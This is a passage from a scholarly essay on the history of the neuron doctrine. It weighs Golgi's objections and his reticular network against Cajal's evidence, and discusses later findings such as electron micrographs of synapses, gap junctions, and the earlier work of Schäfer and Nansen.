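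The episode counts more against those who defended the doctrine after 1897 than against those who accepted it in 1891, when neither the reduced silver stain nor the drawings of Held and Auerbach existed. The later supporters trusted a stain that suited them over one that did not, without an independent reason to think it more complete. Guillery adds that few people noticed when electron microscopy showed that the reticularists' descriptions were right. By then most neuroscientists had accepted the doctrine and were already using it for its main purpose, which was to analyse the nervous system in terms of its parts.

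Guillery worked with Gray and helped to explain the stain's failure, so he has a reason to value the episode highly. But his case does not depend on his recollections alone, because Held's and Auerbach's papers and the 1956 micrographs are all in print.

### A gap of 20 nanometres

Palay and Palade's 1955 picture shows an axon terminal on a cell in the abducens nucleus, a group of motor neurons that control an eye muscle. The terminal and the cell each have their own membrane. The two membranes run side by side, only about 20 nanometres apart, and are thickened where they face each other. The terminal contains mitochondria and a cluster of small vesicles.

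Guillery points out that a gap this narrow is invisible under a light microscope and must have looked like continuity to earlier observers. A reticularist who wrote that a terminal ran into the cell beneath it could have been describing his slide accurately. His opponents could not see the gap either. In tissue stained with the black reaction, they saw where the stain in an axon stopped and inferred that the axon stopped there too.

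Accounts written after 1955 sometimes credit Cajal with foreseeing the gap. R. Douglas Fields writes in Scientific American's *Beyond the Neuron Doctrine* (2006) that in Cajal's view a minuscule gap separated the axon from the next cell's dendrites. But in a 1906 passage that Thomson quotes, Cajal supposed that "a granular cement, or special conducting substance" kept the surfaces of neurons in very close contact. Thomson counts this among Cajal's perceptive predictions, and Gray's micrographs of 1959 partly support it. At one type of synapse, Gray found dense material in the space between the membranes. At the torn edges of his tissue blocks, where many cells had burst, the thickened part of the receiving membrane was still attached to the axon terminal, so something was holding the two together. The electron microscope thus supported both Cajal's claim that the cells are separate and his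 guess that something binds them, but it showed a measurable distance between the membranes, where he had expected contact.

His contemporaries differed on how settled the matter was. Gowers said in *The Neuron and Disease*, an address to a London hospital in October 1897, that the branches of nerve cells "are in truth discontinuous". Sherrington, who had introduced the word "synapse" for the junction between neurons that same year, was more careful. In a passage from his 1906 book that *The dendritic spine story* reproduces, he treated the "existence or non-existence" of a surface separating neurons as a question to discuss.

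Guillery also argues that the electron microscope settled only the neuron doctrine's claim that nerve cells are discontinuous, not the whole doctrine, as is commonly held. A picture of two membranes is not evidence for the claims about embryonic origin, nutrition or function. Some of these claims had good support from other work, such as Cajal's experiments on cut nerves, but the pictures of 1955 added little to that support.

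Even the evidence for contact had a large gap, because anatomists in the mid-1950s did not know where the synapses of the cerebral cortex were. Donald Sholl, a statistician who had joined Young's department, puzzled over this for a long time. Reduced silver showed almost no endings in the cortex. Richardson's stain did not show the finer dendrites or their spines, the tiny projections that cover them in many cortical cells. The black reaction did show the spines, but the slides of the time had no cover slips, so Sholl could not use the most powerful lenses, which work through a drop of oil. Earlier anatomists had disagreed about whether the spines were artefacts, axon terminals stuck to the dendrite, or places where a cell receives signals.

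Gray heard Sholl and Richardson discuss the problem at lunch and examined the cortex with an electron microscope. In 1959, 68 years after Waldeyer named the neuron, he showed that the spines are a main site where cortical cells receive synapses. Until then, any detailed account of how cortical cells meet had relied heavily on analogy with places such as the cerebellum and the spinal cord, where the endings were easier to see. The analogy turned out to be sound, but the evidence for contact without fusion had been much weaker in the cortex than in the places Cajal used to make his case. This part of Guillery's history firmly supports the middle thesis.

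### Exceptions found since the 1950s

Later research has found exceptions to most of the doctrine's claims. Bullock, Bennett and colleagues reviewed the doctrine a century after its beginnings in *The Neuron Doctrine, Redux* (2005). They concluded that part of it has held up in principle, but that it "no longer encompasses important aspects of neuron function". Fields, a co-author, described many of the findings at greater length in *Scientific American* in 2006. The findings concern different claims, and some weaken the doctrine much more than others.

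When a signal crosses an ordinary synapse, the axon releases a chemical that diffuses across the gap, which delays the signal by about a thousandth of a second. In some recordings, physiologists found no delay. Electron micrographs then showed neurons that looked spot-welded together. At these places, now called gap junctions, the cells touch without fusing, and protein channels connect their interiors, letting ions and small organic molecules pass through. Michael Bennett, another of the six authors, and others found that the channels respond to voltage and to chemical reactions in the cells. Some junctions have both chemical and electrical connections.

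Cells joined by gap junctions keep their own membranes and nuclei, so they have not merged into one cell. But a molecule can pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the other, which does not fit Cajal's phrase "in contiguity but not in continuity". How far this vindicates Golgi is disputed, and Fields thinks both sides were right.

In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues also reported in *Science* that the cells of a nerve net in young comb jellies share one continuous membrane, a clear case of fusion. The rule that nerve cells touch without fusing therefore does not hold for all animals. The discovery does not affect the rule for the vertebrate cerebellum, retina or spinal cord, from which Cajal drew most of his evidence.

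**Dynamic polarization.** Later findings have counted against this rule. Michael Kidd, who worked in Gray's laboratory, found contacts in the retina where one dendrite passes signals to another. The physiologist John Eccles and his colleagues showed that one axon can act on another in the spinal cord, and Gray then found contacts between axons there. *The Gliocentric Brain* lists further combinations, including synapses between two cell bodies and from dendrite to axon. Daniel Johnston, also one of the six authors, recorded from inside the dendrites of cells in the rat hippocampus and found that impulses sometimes travelled backwards from the cell body into the dendrites, and that dendrites sometimes fired their own impulses.

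Theodore Bullock raised doubts in 1959 about the claim that the neuron is the nervous system's functional unit. He observed slow changes in the voltage of the cell membrane that affect whether an axon fires and how often. In many small, closely packed neurons, which never fire a sharp impulse, these slow changes spread in every direction. Other researchers later found that neurons release transmitters far from any synapse. In 2006 John Greer and his colleagues bathed a fetal rat in a solution that stopped all synaptic transmission, and circuits in its spinal cord and developing brain kept firing rhythmically together, so something other than ordinary synapses was coordinating the cells.

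Glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, absorb and release transmitters, and some of them receive synapses from axons. *The Gliocentric Brain* calls these synapses an obvious contradiction of the neuron doctrine. They do contradict the proposition, which Golgi had listed, that hardly any nervous tissue exists apart from neurons, but not the claim that neurons are separate cells, because a synapse on a glial cell is also a junction between two cells.

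The claim that each neuron develops from a single embryonic cell has held up best. Those that have been weakened are mostly about how neurons work. This is what one would expect from Guillery's argument, since these claims go furthest beyond cell theory.

### Truth now and justification then

The obvious reply to this list is that later discoveries bear on whether the doctrine is true, not on whether anatomists were justified in accepting it in 1891. Those anatomists had no electron microscope and no electrodes that could record from inside a dendrite, so they could not have found gap junctions, however carefully they worked.

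The reply also removes an argument for the traditional account, because if discoveries made after 1891 cannot discredit the decision to accept the doctrine, they cannot vindicate it either. Palay and Palade showed that the cells at the junction they photographed were separate, as Cajal had claimed, but not that he had already proved it with the black reaction.

The doctrine itself has also changed since 1891, which makes it harder to project the exceptions back to that date. McGuire notes that it was at first mainly a structural claim that nervous tissue consists of discrete cells. More recent writers have called the neuron the unit of computation, or have held that only the activity of neurons matters for behaviour and mental states. Evidence about glia is a serious problem for that last version, which is far from anything in Waldeyer's articles, but less of a problem for the claim that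 nerve cells are separate.

McGuire also distinguishes a causal reading of the doctrine from a methodological one. On the causal reading, neurons are the most important units in the nervous system for the functions in question. On the methodological reading, the doctrine is a commitment to organise research around neurons, which could remain a good policy even if other cells contribute a great deal to those functions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) similarly describes an approximation of the doctrine as still useful for guiding research. McGuire cautions that the two readings are not wholly independent, since the benefits of studying neurons depend partly on what the nervous system is like.

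The reply about hindsight is correct, but it does not apply to all the revisionists' evidence. Held's and Auerbach's drawings were available from 1898, and the micrographs of 1956 showed that people had misjudged them. It is therefore fair to criticize the people who dismissed the drawings, at least if they had no better reason than their confidence in reduced silver.

Later discoveries can also show how reliable an old method was. If a doctor relies on a test that, unknown to anyone, misses most cases of a disease, the doctor is not at fault for trusting a negative result, but that result is still weak evidence that the patient is well. Similarly, the 20-nanometre gap does not make Cajal unreasonable, but it shows that where light microscopists could see both the terminal and the cell beneath it, the junction could have looked the same to them whether or not the two had fused. It is therefore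 fair to ask how strongly their failure to find fusions counted against fusion in 1891, even though the electron microscope was needed to answer the question.

Guillery's evidence supports the middle thesis for the claim that nerve cells touch without fusing, especially in the cortex. The strong thesis would also require showing that the whole doctrine depended on this claim, or that its other claims lacked adequate support too. Guillery's account of the doctrine as a tool counts against the strong thesis, because anatomists could use the doctrine to follow a pathway from one group of cells to the next without knowing what the last few millionths of a millimetre looked like.

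## Golgi's objections and the dispute over how reasonable they were

Long before Guillery reconsidered the neuron doctrine, Golgi argued that the evidence for it was inadequate. His 1906 Nobel lecture has a poor reputation. Berlucchi (2007), in *Riflessioni sull'incontro mancato della neuroistologia di Golgi e Cajal con la neurofisiologia*, calls his attack on the doctrine ill-considered, and Bentivoglio and colleagues write that the occasion greatly damaged his standing in neuroscience. But Golgi claimed both that the arguments for the doctrine failed and that a diffuse nerve network connects the cells, and the first claim could be true even if the second is false.

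Golgi opened by saying that the doctrine was going out of favour, but then admitted that most physiologists, anatomists and pathologists still supported it. He complained that clinicians had to accept it like an article of faith. He then examined whether the neuron is an independent unit in the embryo, in the adult and in function, and concluded that none of Waldeyer's arguments would survive scrutiny. His case depended mainly on five objections.

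### Embryonic cells and missing connections

The evidence that nerve cells start out separate came mainly from His, who had studied human embryos with ordinary stains. Golgi replied that the black reaction shows far more. In a chick embryo on the fourth day of incubation, it reveals surprisingly complex nerve structures, and an observer can follow a fibre from its cell body out of the central nervous system to the tissue that will become muscle. If ordinary stains had missed so much, they could have missed connections too. Golgi thought people believed the cells were independent only because no one could prove a closer connection. He added that cells that start out separate might not stay separate.

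He was right about that last point, but the rest of the objection is weaker. Failing to find a connection is evidence against one to the extent that the method would have revealed it. Golgi gave a reason to distrust ordinary stains, but the black reaction, which he trusted, had not shown the missing connections either. His own example also favoured the doctrine, because a fibre that had grown out of one cell body would be expected to run unbroken from that cell to the muscle. And no stain could have met his demand if it required his opponents to exclude every possible connection.

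Golgi supported the objection with an analogy from skin. Anatomists had thought the cells of the Malpighian layer, deep in the epidermis, were independent until newer methods showed bundles of fibrils passing between them. This was a fair warning about older stains, but Golgi still called the connected units cells. Sotelo (2010), in *Camillo Golgi and Santigo Ramon y Cajal*, notes that a chemical synapse under the electron microscope resembles a modified version of the plates that attach epithelial cells to one another. Such plates hold two cells together without merging them, so the analogy turned out to fit separate nerve cells, which Golgi did not intend.

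### Where the basket fibres go

Golgi conceded that the black reaction made the adult nerve cell look like a unit, since observers could follow its branches a long way without finding a fusion. He thought it easy to understand why the idea had taken hold. But he rejected one of the main observations behind it, the baskets that Cajal had found around the Purkinje cells. He said he had verified that the basket fibres only pass near these cells and continue into a rich network in the granule layer below.

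Golgi had already made this complaint in a letter of 30 May 1902 to the physiologist Luigi Luciani. By then almost every textbook reproduced Cajal's baskets, which, according to Berlucchi, Golgi called a kind of "anatomical gospel" in the service of physiology.

Other people could check this disagreement because it was about what a slide shows. Cajal had set out his evidence in Ramón y Cajal (1889), *Sur l'origine et la direction des prolongations nerveuses de la couche moléculaire*, one of the French papers he wrote for German journals. He had examined the basket-forming branches in humans, cats, dogs, guinea pigs, rabbits, hens and sparrows, and had never seen one cross the granule layer and join the fibres of the white matter. He thought the branches continued past the Purkinje cell body, and that those from several star-shaped cells gathered beneath it into a pointed brush around the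 first stretch of the Purkinje cell's axon. In the sparrow, he could see these brushes with osmic acid alone, as brown cones under the cells, so they were not a product of the silver stain.

Golgi was therefore right that the fibres run on past the cell body, but how far they went remained in dispute. The black reaction was least helpful on this question because it stained the finest threads, at the tip of the brush, only a pale coffee or brick colour. Cajal wrote that it was impossible to say whether the threads fused with one another inside the brush, and that he was inclined to think the brushes were the true endings.

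He was just as careful about the parallel fibres, the long thin axons that granule cells send through the outer layer. He wrote that their visible ends might not be their real ends, because the black reaction might fail to show the rest. But he also argued that the fibres do end. If they ran on indefinitely, they should become more numerous from the centre of each fold towards its extremities, but they seemed to become fewer as the granule layer thinned. He offered no comparable argument for the threads in the brush. By 1906, however, Cajal was citing the baskets as confirmation that nerve cells touch without joining.

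Cajal still had the better case on the evidence available in 1906. He had found the same arrangement in seven species, other stains had shown the baskets, and Kölliker had confirmed much of his work on the cerebellum. Golgi's opposing evidence was his own slides and drawings. But a competent observer could still side with Golgi a generation later. Giuseppe Moruzzi, who became a leading neurophysiologist, studied the cerebellum with both men's stains as a twenty-year-old medical student and concluded that the baskets could not possibly be endings. His supervisor, Antonio Pensa, was a former pupil of Golgi, so this was hardly an independent check. Berlucchi reports that Moruzzi later fully recognised the greatness of Cajal's contributions, whatever the truth about the baskets.

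Electron microscopy supported Cajal's account of where the fibres end, but it also revealed an arrangement that neither man had described. Sotelo explains that the basket axons end around the Purkinje cell's body and the first part of its axon, as Cajal had thought. But in the rat, the brush of fibres around each axon makes no more than two synapses with it. Junctions bind these fibres to one another, and glial processes separate most of them from the axon. Sotelo thinks the brush inhibits the Purkinje cell partly through an electric field. Golgi had said that fibres lying close together without insulation could influence one another without direct contact, and something similar seems to happen here. But the effect runs in one direction and stays at one axon, whereas Golgi expected impulses to spread in any direction.

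### What cut fibres prove

In 1850 the English physiologist Augustus Waller reported that when a nerve fibre is cut, the part separated from its cell body degenerates. Supporters of the neuron doctrine took this as evidence that each neuron is an independent unit, because the damage usually stays within the injured cell. Golgi called the proof "completely worthless". He saw no basis for using Waller's law to argue for the unity of the cell, and he attributed secondary degeneration to a general effect on wide territories of the nervous system. He also denied that this degeneration was evidence against close connections through a network.

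Part of this is sound. A fibre could depend on its own cell body for survival and still pass signals freely to all its neighbours, so degeneration does not show that neurons function independently. If the fibres of Golgi's network touched without fusing, the damage would also stop at the edge of the injured cell, as the doctrine predicts.

But degeneration was still some evidence against fusion. If a fibre's end branches had merged with those of other cells, the severed part would still have been connected to healthy cell bodies, and supporters of fusion would have had to explain why those cell bodies did not keep it alive. Forel had used degeneration to argue against the network in 1887. Golgi's general effect on wide territories doesn't explain the pattern either, since such an effect should cause damage well beyond the injured fibre.

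Golgi himself relied on patterns of damage when he argued that dendrites nourish the cell. In a patient with chorea, he had found calcium deposits in the Purkinje cells, most often in the smallest outer branches of the dendrites. He also cited experiments by Monti, who blocked small blood vessels in the brain and found that damage began at the tips of the dendrites pointing towards the blocked vessel. If such patterns could show the function of dendrites, they could also be evidence of where a neuron ends.

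### A rule without a direct test

Golgi said that physiologists could not directly analyze dynamic polarization, the rule about which direction signals travel within a neuron. He regarded it as one interpretation among several.

Golgi also objected to Cajal's defence of the rule. The sensory cells beside the spinal cord have a single process that divides in a T, with one branch running out to the body and the other into the cord. Signals arrive along the outer branch, so under the rule it has to be a dendrite, although it is long and has a myelin sheath like an axon. Cajal therefore treated the sheath as a secondary feature that the branch needs only because of its length. He later proposed that the impulse passes straight across the T, bypassing the cell body. Golgi replied that the fibres of both branches bend towards the cell body, and that no direct path was visible.

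Golgi's objection was fair, because no one in 1906 could record from inside a single nerve cell, and a rule becomes harder to test when its author adjusts it for awkward cases. Cajal's 1889 paper already contained another awkward case. He had suggested that nervous action might pass from the brush to the body and axon of the Purkinje cell, but under the rule an axon should not receive signals from other cells. Sotelo counts the brush among the first exceptions Cajal accepted to the rule.

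However, there was more indirect evidence about the direction of conduction than Golgi acknowledged. Douglas and Martin (2007) explain in *The butterfly and the loom* that reflexes take longer than conduction along the fibres can account for, and that Sherrington attributed the extra time to the junctions between cells. Sherrington later credited Cajal with showing that nerve circuits have valves where one cell meets the next. Sotelo thinks the rule is wrong about the fibres, since both axons and dendrites can conduct in either direction, but works for most circuits because synapses let signals through only one way.

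Berlucchi finds that both Golgi and Cajal rarely cited physiologists, and that Cajal's last defence of the doctrine, in 1933, does not mention Sherrington's contributions and uses the word "synapse" only once. Golgi's complaint was therefore accurate about Cajal's anatomical argument, but it ignored evidence from outside anatomy. It also seems inconsistent with his own earlier drawings. Bentivoglio and colleagues point out that in an 1883 essay he added arrows to his pictures of neurons, running from the dendrites towards the axon, apparently to show the direction of the impulse.

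### Cells that act in groups

Golgi's last objection was that nerve cells act together rather than individually. His best example was the dentate gyrus, a narrow strip of cortex in the hippocampal region. Its small cells form a neat layer, and each sends a single thin process into a zone of very fine threads. Fibres from elsewhere enter the same zone, branch repeatedly, and interlace with those threads. Since everything that enters or leaves the gyrus seems to pass through this zone, Golgi concluded that all the cells in the gyrus must act as a group.

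Golgi extended the argument to the rest of the brain. He argued that a single nerve fibre, with its collaterals, may be connected to an enormous number of cells in widely separated places. He therefore denied that the brain contains sharply bounded centres, each the only destination of its own fibres. He accepted that there are territories to which most of the fibres go, but thought they merge gradually into their neighbours. He pointed out that experimenters had found the borders of the excitable zones imprecise, and that other regions could sometimes make up for a damaged one.

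This was a reasonable challenge to the claim that the single neuron is the functional unit of the nervous system, but not a good reason to doubt that neurons are separate cells, because separate cells can act in groups. In Cajal's own diagram of the cerebellum, for example, each parallel fibre contacts many Purkinje cells as it crosses the outer layer.

Mazzarello (2006), in *Nets without nodes and vice versa*, gives Golgi more credit. He accepts that the network was wrong, but suggests that Golgi's model was probably the first to relate complex brain function to a web of relationships among nerve cells. Cajal concentrated on the junctions and wrote little about a net with a function of its own. On this view, each man had half of what modern neuroscience needs. The view has some merit, but it uses "net" in two senses. A modern neural network consists of specific connections between particular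 cells, whereas Golgi proposed a common web through which impulses spread without selection. Sotelo also warns against describing the dispute as one between a holistic Golgi and a reductionist Cajal, because these are twenty-first-century terms for two anatomists working with primitive methods.

### Continuity without fusion

Golgi's interest in collective action helps to explain why he did not think fusion was necessary for signals to pass. He even claimed to have adopted this idea before Forel, who wrote, after Golgi's work, that he saw less and less reason to think nerve transmission required unbroken connection. *How Camillo Golgi became "the Golgi"* (Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro, 2009) accordingly describes his network as axons joined by either fusion or intimate contact.

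This flexibility protected Golgi's theory from much of Cajal's evidence. Free endings count against a fused network, but Golgi could have accepted that a fibre ends freely and still held that impulses spread from it to everything nearby. The deeper disagreement was about selectivity, since Cajal thought particular fibres deliver signals to particular cells. To refute the looser version of the network, anatomists or physiologists had to show that signals keep to definite routes.

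However, Golgi did not distinguish between the two versions. After saying that fusion was unnecessary, he concluded that the network "proves the anatomical and functional continuity between nerve cells". Close contact between fibres might make the cells functionally continuous, but it would not make them anatomically continuous, and the neuron doctrine denied anatomical continuity.

### The allies Golgi refused

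Golgi could have cited several recent opponents of the doctrine. The most useful was István Apáthy, a Hungarian zoologist who had traced neurofibrils from one nerve cell to the next in worms and described a diffuse network between them. Golgi praised the preparations and said that the results, taken at face value, should destroy the neuron theory. But Apáthy had worked on invertebrates, and Golgi found nothing in his preparations that justified extending the results to vertebrates.

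He was equally strict with the theory that nerve fibres form from chains of cells, which Cajal spent much of his own lecture opposing. Aldo Perroncito, working in Golgi's laboratory, had found that the new fibres in a regenerating nerve always come from existing fibres still connected to their cell of origin. Golgi accepted this result as evidence against the chain theory, but denied that it proved that each fibre comes from one corresponding cell, because he thought fibres were connected through their collaterals inside the brain and spinal cord. He also found the evidence that a nerve cell forms from several embryonic cells hardly conclusive.

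Golgi even declined to use the "Golgi net" as support for his theory of a diffuse nerve network. Albrecht Bethe had given that name to a covering on the surface of nerve cells, and others had treated it as an important organ of nervous action. Golgi said it was a sheath of uncertain nature, perhaps related to glia, and had nothing to do with his network. His caution was justified, since neuroscientists now classify these coverings, called perineuronal nets, as part of the material between cells. He also dismissed Franz Nissl's theory of the grey matter as speculation.

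Golgi thought that recent studies of fibrils inside nerve cells had not settled the neuron question either way, and he still described Cajal's results with the reduced silver stain as the finest on the subject. He was therefore not using every available argument against Cajal, though he held his own network to a lower standard of evidence.

### A network that appeared late in the drawings

Golgi said in his Nobel lecture that he had always regarded the diffuse network as a distinct anatomical entity, not a mere hypothesis. His early drawings do not support this claim. *The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi* (Raviola and Mazzarello, 2011) examines the drawings in Golgi's papers from 1873 to 1885. In the cerebellum and the olfactory bulb, he drew the branching axons of different cells as separate trees. His drawings for the Nobel lecture, by contrast, show branching and merging fibres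 throughout the granule layer of the cerebellum.

This helps to reconcile their finding with Douglas and Martin's remark that Golgi's and Cajal's drawings of the cerebellum are so alike that one person might almost have drawn them all. The remark fits the separate trees in Golgi's early papers much better than the merged network of 1906.

Raviola and Mazzarello connect the change with a lecture in defence of the reticular theory, but the change came at least four years before the lecture. Golgi enclosed a drawing of the cerebellar cortex with his 1902 letter to Luciani, and Berlucchi identifies it as one he later used in Stockholm. Golgi had referred to the network much earlier, in the legend to a plate of cells from the human cerebral cortex in his 1885 monograph. According to Bentivoglio and colleagues, he explained there that the axon had become too thin to follow and was "destined to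 get lost in the diffuse net". Golgi thus believed in the network while he was still drawing separate trees, and he inferred it partly from fibres that disappeared from view.

Golgi may have seen more in his later slides. He returned to nerve tissue in the 1890s after several years of work on malaria and modified his stain, probably to make it less dark. But a more complete stain would not by itself show that threads crossing at different depths were joined, and he does not explain in the lecture how he told a junction from a crossing.

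His surviving slides suggest how he could have confused the two. Bentivoglio and colleagues examined 38 slides of nerve tissue from his laboratory, 13 of them from the cerebellum. The two sections they measured, one from the hippocampus and one from the cerebral cortex, were between 0.15 and 0.2 millimetres thick, about twice as thick as Cajal's. They could follow an axon only a short way from its cell body. In the white matter of the cerebellum, they saw parallel bundles of axons converge on a meshwork of fibres that ran in different directions and overlapped at different depths. They think Golgi probably lost track of individual fibres where the bundles met. Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro likewise describe the network as an illusion created by superimposed and interlocking axons.

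This explanation is plausible, but the slides cannot confirm it. Most of Golgi's preparations have disappeared, and most of the surviving cerebellar slides contain only fragments of tissue with heavy silver deposits. No one has identified the slide behind the 1906 drawing. The researchers also did not use their strongest lenses, to avoid damaging the collection. The surviving slides show that Golgi's method could easily produce the appearance of a network, but not that this drawing came about that way.

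### Luciani and the sense of touch

Luigi Luciani, who had made important discoveries about the cerebellum, objected to Golgi's views using evidence from sensation rather than microscope slides. He had printed Golgi's letter in the first edition of his physiology textbook in 1905 and at first gave Golgi's views lukewarm support, but he had changed his mind by the sixth edition in 1923. A person can feel touches at different points on the skin separately, and different points on the retina also produce separate sensations. Luciani considered these facts irreconcilable with a diffuse network.

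The spinal cord illustrates his reasoning. In Golgi's account, the fibres from two neighbouring fingertips disappear into the same network there. If impulses can pass in any direction between fibres that lie close together, nothing keeps the two signals apart, so the brain should be unable to tell which finger was touched.

Luciani published this version of the objection seventeen years after the Nobel lecture, but the facts it required had been known since the 1830s, when Ernst Heinrich Weber measured the smallest distance at which people can feel two points separately. Golgi accepted in his lecture that most fibres from a given part of the body go to a particular territory, to which they have a more direct and intimate connection, and this might explain a rough sense of location. But to explain how people distinguish two nearby points, he would have had to accept that signals keep to fairly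 definite routes, which would have made the network much less diffuse.

Luciani wrote that the neuron hypothesis meets the demands of physiology better than the network does, but is far from meeting all of them. He also used Golgi's own words against him, citing the statement at the start of Golgi's 1885 monograph that the main task of modern anatomy was to answer the most urgent questions of physiology.

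This is the strongest objection to Golgi because it applies whether or not the fibres fuse. Even if Cajal had been wrong about free endings, physiologists would still have had to explain how signals stay separate.

### Gap junctions, glia and chemical diffusion

Several writers have nevertheless tried to rehabilitate Golgi with discoveries made long after his death. Kruger (2006) says in the subtitle of *Whither withered Golgi?* that it is "time for revival", and he points to gap junctions and to transmitters released away from synapses. But he also says that Cajal's side refuted the web of nerve fibres, and that no one could have recognised these other features until recently. He is really arguing for a wider idea of how neurons communicate.

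Agnati, Guidolin and colleagues (2023, *Brain Structure and Function*) use chemical diffusion as their main example. In what they call volume transmission, a signalling chemical spreads through the fluid between cells and acts on targets some distance away. Dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin work mainly in this way in the mammalian brain. Agnati and colleagues write that this diffuse communication may, "in some way", remind us of Golgi's network. The resemblance is limited because, although many targets can share a chemical signal, only cells with the right receptors can respond to it, whereas an impulse in Golgi's network would pass to every neighbouring fibre.

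Saceleanu, Covache-Busuioc and colleagues (2022), in *An Important Step in Neuroscience*, go further and write that recent studies make the reticular theory relevant again. They point to astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells that gap junctions connect into a large functional unit. They also suggest that the many glial cells in the cerebellum and hippocampus explain why Golgi defended his theory so fiercely. But Golgi said that his network consisted exclusively of nerve filaments, so a network of astrocytes, though it may be important to the brain, is not the one he described.

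Berlucchi rejects these comparisons. He writes that volume transmission obviously has nothing to do with Golgi's network. Gap junctions join the bodies or dendrites of neighbouring neurons, whereas Golgi's network consists of axon branches that may meet far from their cell bodies. In Berlucchi's view, only a true fusion of axons would vindicate Golgi, and he knew of no evidence for one. Fusion would let electrical signals travel in every direction through every node, with countless short circuits. He finds it ironic and slightly insulting to defend Golgi on physiological grounds while conceding that Golgi was wrong about the anatomy, because Golgi ranked anatomical evidence far above physiological evidence.

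Berlucchi is right that the modern discoveries do not restore the network, but his test is stricter than Golgi's own position, because Golgi did not regard fusion as necessary. Moruzzi made a similar point in 1946 when discussing how epileptic seizures spread through the cortex. He thought that whether fibres were continuous or merely close together mattered less to a physiologist than whether they could influence one another outside synapses. If that influence was the main claim of Golgi's theory, later research has given it some support, but has not supported his belief in an axonal web that carries impulses indiscriminately throughout the grey matter.

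The fused nerve net reported in comb jellies in 2023 meets Berlucchi's demand for fusion, but comb jellies are only very distantly related to the animals Golgi studied. Golgi had refused to apply Apáthy's findings in worms to vertebrates without further evidence. By the same standard, the comb jelly finding can't vindicate Golgi's account of the human brain.

### Sound objections and an unsound alternative

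Golgi could show that an argument for the neuron doctrine was weak just by showing that its evidence did not establish its conclusion. He succeeded with dynamic polarization and with the claim that single neurons are the units of function. He was also right that neither separate cells in the embryo nor degeneration after a cut could prove that adult neurons are independent in every sense. His account of the basket fibres was mistaken, although the finest parts of the brushes were hard to see, as his argument required.

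However, Golgi's objections to the neuron doctrine were not evidence for his own diffuse network, and they apply to the network at least as strongly. He complained that people called nerve cells independent because they could not see a connection, yet he treated fibres as part of a network when he could no longer see where they went. He said that no direct physiological test supported dynamic polarization, but he had no such test for impulses that spread in any direction. He also had no good explanation of how separate sensations stay separate when they pass through a common web, a problem the neuron doctrine handled better.

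An anatomist in 1906 could therefore accept several of Golgi's objections and still have good reason to prefer the neuron doctrine to his network. Anatomists could also leave the nature of the junctions open. Antonio Pensa, the former pupil who had supervised Moruzzi, later taught that even the best preparations could not show with certainty whether the fibrils of the network were continuous or only touching. He proposed that signals sometimes cross synapses and sometimes spread through the network. His doubt about the fibrils was reasonable given what a light microscope could show, but he had no better evidence than Golgi that the network existed.

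## What the evidence could show by 1891 and by 1906

Pensa was unsure whether the finest fibrils join or only touch. This uncertainty leads to the first disagreement between the traditional account and its critics, over how much anatomists could have known about the junctions before the electron microscope. To judge between the two views, it helps to ask whether the investigator behind each piece of evidence would have seen anything different if the cells had fused.

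Edward Schäfer and Fridtjof Nansen looked for fusions between nerve cells and found none, so the value of their results depends on how likely their methods were to reveal one. Wilhelm His studied how nerve cells grow and August Forel studied how they waste away, and neither approach required seeing a junction.

### Schäfer's jellyfish

Schäfer's work began with a question about whether jellyfish have nerves. In *Some Concepts of Nerve Structure and Function in Britain, 1875-1885*, French describes how the physiologist George Romanes cut the rim off a jellyfish's bell. The rest of the bell stopped beating, though it still contracted when he pinched it or gave it an electric shock. Romanes then made overlapping cuts from both sides, so that no straight path remained. Waves of contraction still passed through until he narrowed the strip to a certain point, when they stopped completely. He concluded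 that the waves travelled along a dense mesh of connected conducting lines, but he could not see them. In the late summer of 1877 he asked his friend Schäfer, of University College London, to look for them.

Schäfer stained the tissue with gold chloride and found a layer of interlacing nerve fibres on the underside of the bell. The fibres were only a few millimetres long, and he could trace individual ones. They often ran close beside one another, but each was "nowhere structurally continuous" with any other. Schäfer wrote that this seemed almost incredible at first, because Romanes's cuts appeared to require a continuous network. He suggested that a fibre might act on its neighbour by induction, electrical or otherwise, where the two lay side by side.

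Schäfer's surprise makes his observation more credible, because he had expected to find junctions and had no motive for overlooking them. The Royal Society's referees still hesitated. Ray Lankester thought the fibres were probably connective tissue, because all known nerves branched and connected with something, and these fibres did neither. Allen Thomson favoured publication, but on Schäfer's slides he saw some fibres that divided finely and faded into the surrounding tissue. The Society asked Schäfer to withdraw the paper until he had done more work, then printed it after Oskar and Richard Hertwig published on the same subject.

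Lankester's reasoning would have ruled out ever discovering an unconnected nerve, because he took a lack of connections to show that a fibre was not a nerve. Thomson's observation is more troublesome, because a fibre that fades from view may continue where the stain no longer shows it.

Romanes was sceptical too, but by 1885 he had accepted the result. He suggested that fibres in the spinal cord might also influence one another without being continuous, since no one had traced a continuous path there. Few anatomists noticed the work, and according to French, even Cajal seems never to have learned of it. Schäfer's finding was therefore available in 1891 but probably did little to persuade anyone, and an anatomist who knew of it would still have needed a reason to extend it from jellyfish to vertebrates.

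### Nansen's search for a fusion

Nansen, then a young curator at the Bergen Museum and later famous as a polar explorer, studied the question in a wider range of animals. *The Structure and Combination of the Histological Elements of the Central Nervous System* (1887) covers his work on limpets, worms, lobsters, sea squirts, the small fish-like lancelet and the hagfish. He chose groups as distantly related as possible, so that any structure they shared might be common to most animals with a developed nervous system.

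He also used several techniques on the same tissues. He teased fresh nerves apart in the animal's own blood and recommended drawn-glass needles for this. He soaked other pieces in weak alcohol or potassium dichromate until the cells came loose. He cut sections as thin as five thousandths of a millimetre. Bock reports that he had gone to Pavia in April 1886 to learn more about the black reaction. He adapted the reaction to the spinal cord of the hagfish. It worked very well in the lobster, moderately in sea squirts and hardly at all in molluscs.

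Several earlier writers had described a nervous net in the "dotted substance", the fibrous core of an invertebrate's nerve centres. Nansen found that they had misread their sections. The core consists of fine, tightly packed tubes running in all directions, and in a thin slice their cut walls look like a mesh. When he pulled the substance apart, the tubes separated and he saw no junctions between them.

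He then looked for direct unions between the branches of nerve cells. Whenever he thought he had found one, the strongest lenses showed it to be an optical illusion. In a few cases he did see short bridges between neighbouring cells, but he took these for remnants of cell division. He reasoned that if nerve cells usually connected through such unions, they ought to be common, yet he had not found one certain example in a great many preparations. He concluded that direct union between the branches "does not exist, as a rule". He also argued that many of the lobster's nerve cells have only one process, which runs into the dotted substance, so they have no dendrites with which to join their neighbours.

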